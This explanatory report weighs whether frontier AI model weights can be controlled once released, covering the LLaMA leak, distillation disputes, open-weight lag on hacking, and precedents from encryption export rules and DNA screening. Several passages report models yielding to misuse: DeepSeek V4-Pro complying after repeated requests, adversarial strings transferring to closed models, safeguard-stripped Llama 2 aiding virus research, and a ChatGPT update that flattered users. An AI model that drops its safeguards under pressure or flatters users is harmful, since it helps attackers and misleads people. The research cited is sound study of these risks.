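A government could use a register of chips to see who is able to train a frontier model. But training produces a file of weights, which someone can copy and take elsewhere without moving any of the registered chips. Some people conclude from this that controlling AI is pointless, while others conclude that control has to come before anyone publishes the weights.

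### Copying, reproducing and running a model

A utility that wants a second reactor has to build one. Having the drawings saved very little time or money on the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which share a design. Each took about ten years to build, and together they cost about $35 billion.

Someone can replicate a frontier model by copying its weights, training another model until it has the same abilities, or running more copies of weights they already hold. These three methods have very different costs.

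Copying a model's weights is fast and costs almost nothing. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection, which many households can buy, transfers it in 2 hours and 20 minutes. The size is realistic, since DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above a trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

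A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can make copying slower. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take almost ten days to copy, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit does not slow further copying once anyone outside has the file.

Training a model with the same abilities costs far more, but that cost falls quickly. If a training run costs $100 million today and the cost of reaching the same ability drops threefold a year, it will cost about $3.7 million in three years (100 ÷ 27). If the cost drops sixfold a year, it will be about $0.5 million (100 ÷ 216). Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed halves every eight months, which is nearly a threefold drop each year. The fast end of their range is a little over fivefold, and cheaper chips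 would lower the cost further. If a government licenses a handful of companies, a small firm could therefore afford three years later to train what only those companies could train before.

These figures leave out a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that DeepSeek claimed to have trained a rival to the best American models for just $6 million. That sum covered the final training run of its V3 model, but not failed experiments, salaries or chip purchases. A newcomer also needs people who know how to train such a model.

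Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips holds about 190 gigabytes, so the example model needs at least six. In practice, someone running it would use a server with eight, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. One server can handle many users' requests at once, but a thousand servers cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip controls therefore still limit how widely people can use a model whose weights are public.

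| What someone wants | Rough cost | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the 1.05-terabyte weights | Up to a few hundred dollars, for a disk | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| A newly trained model with the same abilities | $100 million now, perhaps $0.5–3.7 million in three years | Months |
| One more running copy | Several hundred thousand dollars for a server, or rent by the hour | Minutes, once the server is there |
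| A second reactor, at Vogtle's prices | $17 billion | Ten years |

An attacker may not need to own any servers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had several of them attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. Smaller models can run on a consumer's graphics card, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in 2025 that such models match the best models from a year or less earlier.

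### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the files through a file-sharing system in which each downloader also passes pieces of the files on to others. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model was 130 gigabytes, which would take about 17 minutes to download on the line in the example.

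A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, which they made by training the same model on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca followed instructions much better than the original, and the whole project cost less than $600.

Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but people kept sharing them. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

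Meta's application process therefore kept the weights private for about a week. The leak is good evidence that a developer can't give a file to many people and expect to keep control of it. It is weaker evidence that publishing weights is harmless, though people sometimes cite it for that. LLaMA was well behind the best models of its time, and nobody feared that it could hack into a bank.

### How far open-weight models lag

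Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Researchers usually measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by the time since a closed model first did equally well. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag on its general index of ability had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

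In July, AISI estimated the lag for hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also tested models on longer attacks, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

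| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese against American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

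The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public test, and companies that need to attract attention have good reason to. But people who test Chinese models privately often have to use another company's servers, which may run the models badly and make the gap look bigger than it is.

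An average lag also does little to predict how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved so sharply at hacking that AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would make the same leap on the same schedule. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model also helped with attacks without any resistance.

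A model that trails the frontier can still do damage. The security company CrowdStrike reports that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost roughly $1,000.

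### The dispute over distillation

Alpaca was an early example of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected about 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

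Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is sceptical about how much Chinese companies gained from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1 per cent of the total and too few to matter much. The other two companies may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which could have helped them considerably. But distillation sometimes makes the weaker model worse. The best models also increasingly learn by trial and error, and a competitor's answers can't replace a model's own attempts.

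Anthropic says the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on American models, whereas Interconnects does not consider distillation crucial. Neither has measured its effect, which would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and only the accused companies could do that.

The US government took up the accusations in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted the timing. Their doubt was reasonable. Because of its suspension, Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July. That was hardly enough time to build a model, though it was enough to refine one. *AI experts blast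 US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the government had published no evidence.

Interconnects thought it almost impossible to stop distillation completely, and much harder than stopping shipments of chips. Anthropic said later, in October, that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure is Anthropic's own and does not cover other companies' models. If it is right, and if distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, the lag of open-weight models should grow over the next year. That would be a fair test of both claims, although Chinese companies have also begun to withhold some abilities, which would lengthen the measured lag too.

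### Why nobody can recall the weights

Aviation authorities could ground the 737 MAX because an airliner needs airports, crews and insurance and is hard to hide. When a company withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it and patients soon use up what they have. Anthropic switched Fable off for all its customers in one day.

None of this works for weights that people have downloaded. A website can delete its copy, and companies that obey the law may delete theirs, but the people a government most wants to stop will keep the file, which does not wear out or expire. According to AISI, a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, block particular users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections that stay with the file, but whoever holds the weights can often remove it cheaply.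 AISI's testers did not have to remove it from DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when the model refused a task, they repeated the request until it complied.

Honest users also value this permanence. A hospital that built its software on Fable would have lost access to it for 19 days in June because of a dispute it had no part in. If the hospital had run an open-weight model on its own machines, neither the developer nor the government could have switched the model off, and patient records would have stayed on site.

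### Flaws that every copy shares

Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Wording that gets one copy to ignore its safeguards will work on all of them, much as one faulty design affected every 737 MAX. A company that uses a second copy to check the first copy's work also gains less than it might expect, because both tend to make the same mistakes. Reactor engineers avoid such shared failures by using different kinds of pumps.

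Even different models sometimes share a flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models descended from LLaMA to search for strings of odd characters that would make a model answer harmful questions. Many of the strings also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They worked often on OpenAI's models and rarely on Anthropic's.

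A developer that hosts its model can correct it for everyone at once. When Fable returned in July, every customer got the new filter. Bad changes reach everyone just as fast. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had begun to flatter people and endorse foolish plans, and reversed the update within days. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

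### Is control futile, or must it come first?

Both sides of the argument over licensing accept that nobody can recall published weights. But control is futile only if someone the law cannot reach will soon publish an equally capable model, and if the delay gained by restrictions does more harm than good, for instance because nobody would use the time to prepare. David Sacks relied on the first of these premises when he called for stronger government systems instead of limits on American companies. But strengthening those systems takes time, so his advice is also a reason to value a delay.

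The conclusion that control has to come before release also depends on three other premises. The model must let people do serious harm that they could not easily do already. An authority must be able to intervene before release. And the time gained must be worth having, either because nobody else will soon publish an equally capable model or because defenders can do enough before somebody does.

The writer Sebastian Mallaby defends this conclusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He wants a federal authority to test frontier models before release, as the FDA does with drugs, and to forbid the release of any that would help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. He rejects the objection that nobody can regulate software because it crosses borders invisibly, since developers have to train the models on huge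 clusters of chips, which are easy to see.

This is a good answer as long as training frontier models requires such clusters. But Mallaby also expects China to match Mythos within 8 to 15 months and then, unless its habits change, to publish the weights. An American licence would not prevent that. Mallaby recognises the problem, and would give up some chip export controls if China agreed to help keep such models from criminals and terrorists. For open-weight models, his case for testing before release therefore depends on an agreement that does not exist.

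Chinese companies may already be becoming more cautious about releasing models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. If this continues, the premise that somebody will publish everything within months becomes less certain. But only one company needs to publish, and more companies will be able to as training costs fall.

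A delay also helps more with some dangers than with others. Six months is plenty of time to shorten the gap between writing a Firefox fix and delivering it, but far too little to replace the old equipment in a country's hospitals and water plants.

### Marginal risk and staged release

Whether a model adds to the harm people can already do is a factual question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to assess how much risk an open-weight model adds to what people could do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. The analyst should first describe the threat, the risk that exists without the model, and the defences already in place. The analyst should then give evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how easily people can defend against it, and state the assumptions.

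They compared published studies with this list and found most of them incomplete, so the research could not show how much risk open-weight models add. In their own worked examples, they judged the added risk from automatic searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can run the same searches. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because image models had made these easy to produce and there was little defence.

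That judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, and the Firefox experiment shows how it might change. Skilled attackers have long studied security fixes to learn what was broken, but GLM-5.3 makes this possible at a low price and with less skill. A fairly clear defence is for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to deliver its fixes sooner. An analyst would also want to know whether closed models refuse to do the same work. The added risk seems real but manageable for a browser that updates itself, and probably larger for software that does not.

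The test has a weakness when developers release models one after another. Suppose each new open-weight model gets two steps further through AISI's 32-step attack than the one before. No single release adds much to what people could already do with the last one, but after 16 releases anyone with the latest weights can complete the whole attack. Comparing every model with what people could do on a fixed date would avoid this.

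Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues put more weight on the fact that publication is permanent. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), they argue that a developer can always release a model later but can't undo the release, so it should find out as much as possible before publishing. They accept that openness has great benefits, including outside scrutiny and less power for a few companies, and their argument covers only the most capable models. For those, they suggest staged release, in which the developer lets a few people use the model or publishes a weaker version, watches what happens, and then decides whether to go further. Meanwhile, it can give selected researchers deeper access and pay outsiders to find flaws.

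OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write fake news. It published the smallest version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The process took nearly nine months, which is longer than most current estimates of how long competitors take to match a new model. A company that waited as long today would probably see a competitor publish an equal model first. Staged release can still work if the stages are short or competitors wait too.

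### The rules on open weights

No major government requires every developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some of the paperwork required for closed ones. The exemption doesn't cover models that the law treats as a systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. The Act also lets the European Commission demand that a company withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, this would remove the official download but have little effect on copies elsewhere.

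California's 2025 AI law covers both open and closed frontier models. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, but it does not stop them from publishing weights.

American federal rules have done little to restrict open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted published weights. A company could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation or adopted a general policy on it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*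 (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are public. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

China's proposed controls go furthest. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of large models. A model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on a recognised measure. Until the rule is final, companies have to register such exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that customers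 abroad could still use the models through websites and apps without a licence. The draft rightly distinguishes a hosted model from a file that leaves the developer's control.

The thresholds would cover fewer models than they seem to. According to ChinaTalk, no published Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and only four have two trillion parameters. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model in the example would need a licence only if it made one of the top-ten lists, and these lists often differ. Weights that are already public would stay exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish new models before the rule takes effect. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. An official who wants to keep valuable technology in China may withhold much the same weights as one who fears hackers, but could also license a dangerous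 model to a friendly buyer.

A similar licence in the United States, unlike China's, would have to contend with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, but advises Congress to include speech protections in any licensing law either way. American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of encryption software.

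## Encryption software and published virus sequences

For much of the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. People could copy it as easily as they now copy model weights, and by 2000 the government had mostly given up. Biologists have also openly published the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. But anyone who wants to turn a published sequence into a virus also needs DNA, and governments are starting to control who can buy it.

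### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States and Britain had benefited greatly from reading enemy messages in the Second World War. American law therefore listed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and wanted foreign encryption to stay weak.

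The NSA also worried about research. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering institute that a conference talk by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, could break export law. The talk was about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

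By the early 1990s ordinary businesses wanted encryption too. The government let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all but adds almost none for the user. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second.

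| Key length | Possible keys | Time for that machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Netscape, whose web browser was then the most popular, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

### PGP and the printed source code

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) on 5 June 1991. Giacomello suggests that date as the start of the "cryptowars". Zimmermann gave the program away, other people posted it online, and copies were soon abroad. The cipher in the first version turned out to be weak. In 1992, volunteers released the second version, which used a Swiss cipher, from the Netherlands and New Zealand, where American export law could not stop them. US Customs investigated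 Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The export rules covered software but not books. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in the book. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in 1995. Two years later, supporters sent a newer version to Europe as more than 6,000 printed pages, and volunteers scanned them to rebuild the program legally. This would be impractical with a large model. Printing the 1.05-terabyte file from the earlier example, at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page, would take about 420 million pages.

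### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication.

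An appeals court agreed with him in May 1999, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but his case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on them. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were justified.

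Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that these cases do not give people a general right to distribute model weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read weights that way. One reply is that researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them communicates something. This seems enough to make a court look closely at a ban, but most people download weights to run the model, and a court could reasonably treat that use differently.

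### Why the controls ended

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government retreated in stages. In 1996 it eased the rules for banks and for products with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key. In 1998 it allowed 56-bit encryption generally, and stronger encryption for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and it relaxed its plans further before issuing the final rules in January 2000. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the computer industry regarded those rules as a victory.

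Easy copying alone cannot explain the retreat, because PGP was abroad in 1991 and the controls lasted almost nine more years. Foreign supply made the controls harder to defend. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so refusing a licence often just gave the sale to a foreign company. Commercial pressure probably mattered most, since the government first relaxed the controls for the customers American companies most wanted to serve. The courts probably had most influence on the special treatment of published source code, which people could put online from 2000 after just notifying the government.

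Two of these causes clearly apply to open-weight models, which are easy to copy and which Chinese companies already publish. But OpenAI and Anthropic have much less commercial reason to fight a rule against exporting weights than American software companies had to fight the encryption rules. Netscape had to put strong encryption on its foreign customers' computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic can sell access to a model abroad and keep the weights at home.

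The controls also had more effect than the story of PGP suggests. People who wanted strong encryption could get it, but millions of others used whatever came with their browser. This suited the NSA, which wanted to read as much foreign traffic as possible. By contrast, a control on dangerous model weights could let ordinary users have a model a little late, but it would have to stop the few people determined to misuse it. The encryption rules failed to stop determined people.

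Export-grade encryption, which used weak keys, was still a security risk long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using it.

### Whether the feared harm came

Officials feared that encryption would stop them from listening in on criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau write that police and intelligence agencies expected to lose sources because of commercial encryption. The United States did not bring the old policy back even after the attacks of 2001.

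For years encryption did little harm to police work. American courts began to publish figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001 and first reported wiretaps that police could not decrypt in 2012, when there were four. By 2019, after phone makers and messaging services had made strong encryption standard, there were hundreds. The figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful, as well as what intelligence agencies lost, which is secret. But police have also gained location records and other data that hardly existed in 1991. In 2020 European police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and the hack led to thousands of arrests.

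Criminals also use encryption for extortion, which the public debate had mostly overlooked. They break into hospitals and companies, encrypt the files, and demand payment for the key. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described such attacks in 1996, well before they became a large criminal business.

Encryption did not bring the disaster the government predicted, as most people who cite the dispute against AI controls point out. This is weak evidence about AI, because encryption mainly protects whoever uses it. A longer key adds little computation for the user but makes an eavesdropper's task far harder. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders have to deliver a repair to every machine. They get no advantage comparable to a longer key. Supporters of open weights can fairly answer that a hospital running its own model gains privacy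 too, but that benefit comes mostly from ordinary models, which few people want to restrict.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, American scientists published the last parts of the genome of the influenza virus that killed around 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In the same week, researchers at a government laboratory reported that they had reconstructed the virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had reviewed the work and voted unanimously to allow its publication. The scientists hoped the work would help health authorities recognise dangerous new strains and prepare vaccines and drugs.

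Writing in *The New York Times*, the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy protested against the genome's publication. They thought it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because the virus would be easier to make than a bomb. They wanted governments to share such sequences only with suitable scientists.

Nobody is known to have misused the sequence in the 21 years since its publication, but it is unclear whether people lacked the skill, the materials or the wish. Some biologists think skill is the main barrier. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts these biologists' argument that much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological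 weapons in the 1990s failed.

### The moratorium on flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how a bird flu virus might become able to spread through the air between mammals. The virus had killed about half the people known to have caught it. In December the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

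On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting about a year. Like the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, they belonged to a small field that depended on public money. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had already done their experiments, and the pause could not settle what to do with the results.

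Scientists and health officials who met at the World Health Organization in February preferred delaying full publication to leaving out the details, partly because nobody had a working system for giving the details only to people who needed them. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his final version to an American journal, and then granted it. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

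An AI company that finds something dangerous in a new model could face the same problem. Before the company can share the model only with trusted researchers, someone must decide who those researchers are, how to check them and who is responsible for leaks. The flu researchers tried to settle these questions while editors were waiting to publish.

### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this step the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and ask questions before shipping anything suspicious.

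In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered 78 letters of the smallpox virus's 185,000-letter genome, using an invented company name and the address of a London house. The fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. Consortium members are thought to make about 80 per cent of the DNA that companies produce worldwide.

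President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the first American screening requirement. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Federally funded researchers would have had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that declared they screened orders. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and it appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

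NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a charity that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders of 50 letters or more, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
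- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so a company's word is no longer enough.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

The main gap is that private buyers can still use any supplier. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. If federally funded organisations also accounted for three-quarters of American spending, the policy would directly cover 23 to 30 per cent of purchases worldwide. The real figure is probably lower, because private drug companies buy a great deal. NIST also has to do most of this work without a guarantee of extra money.

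Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want this. Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. The European Union is considering a law that would bind every supplier, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, although its largest suppliers have joined the consortium. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are Chinese.

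### How well suppliers comply

The evidence on compliance looks contradictory. A 2015 study cited by Epstein and colleagues found that nearly all American DNA suppliers were already following the voluntary guidance. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, large companies commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. But when Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT tested 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, 36 shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza genome that together would have been enough to rebuild the virus. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt stresses that even companies that check their orders shipped the fragments.

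The findings are compatible, because a company can follow the guidance and still miss a danger that the guidance doesn't cover. No supplier could see what the others were sending, so screening requires suppliers to share information as well as check their own orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the charity Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, a target the industry seems far from meeting.

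AI may make screening harder by designing sequences that behave like a known toxin without closely resembling it. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, reported that screening programs had missed many such designs. After software updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so they could not say how many of the missed designs were dangerous.

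Esvelt and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcome the November policy but think it leaves too much out, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Gronvall points out that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering a whole new sequence. The policy requires new DNA-making machines to block unapproved jobs, but it only encourages manufacturers to buy back the many machines already in laboratories.

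### Which precedent fits AI

A ban on publishing model weights would resemble the encryption rules, because it would restrict the information itself. Checking whoever rents or buys the computers would be closer to DNA screening. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing and report those who seem dangerous. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule for foreign customers.

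A DNA supplier needs the sequence to fill an order, while a cloud company only has to know how many chips the customer wants and for how long. Inspecting the customer's work could expose trade secrets. Biologists had a similar worry, and a free screening system called SecureDNA now compares orders with its list of hazards while both are encrypted. Nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous models to compare a customer's weights with, and a little retraining changes a model's file.

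The more serious difference is that the physical requirement for AI keeps shrinking as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing, whereas the genome of the 1918 virus will always be about 13,500 letters long. Controls on chips and cloud computing can therefore delay a new ability but can't hold it back for decades. DNA screening is weakening too, as laboratories buy their own synthesis machines, but the new policy at least tries to build the check into the machines.

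The virus comparison also assumes that a sequence is useless to people without laboratory skill, but a model may supply some of that skill. Anjali Gopal and colleagues, including Esvelt, tested this in 2023 by asking volunteers to pretend they wanted to obtain the 1918 virus. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed gave some of them most of the information they would have needed. Critics objected that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. By 2026, models were outscoring expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedure, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

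Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted ordinary laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The result supports the biologists who stress tacit knowledge, but so few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, and models have improved since.

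If models do erode that barrier, the purchase of DNA becomes more important. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calling for compulsory screening. Martin Hellman, whose team gave the talk that the NSA employee had warned about, signed it too. His signature is consistent with giving that talk, since a supplier can refuse to ship DNA without anyone censoring a paper. Compulsory screening would also work against someone using a downloaded model that its developer can no longer switch off.

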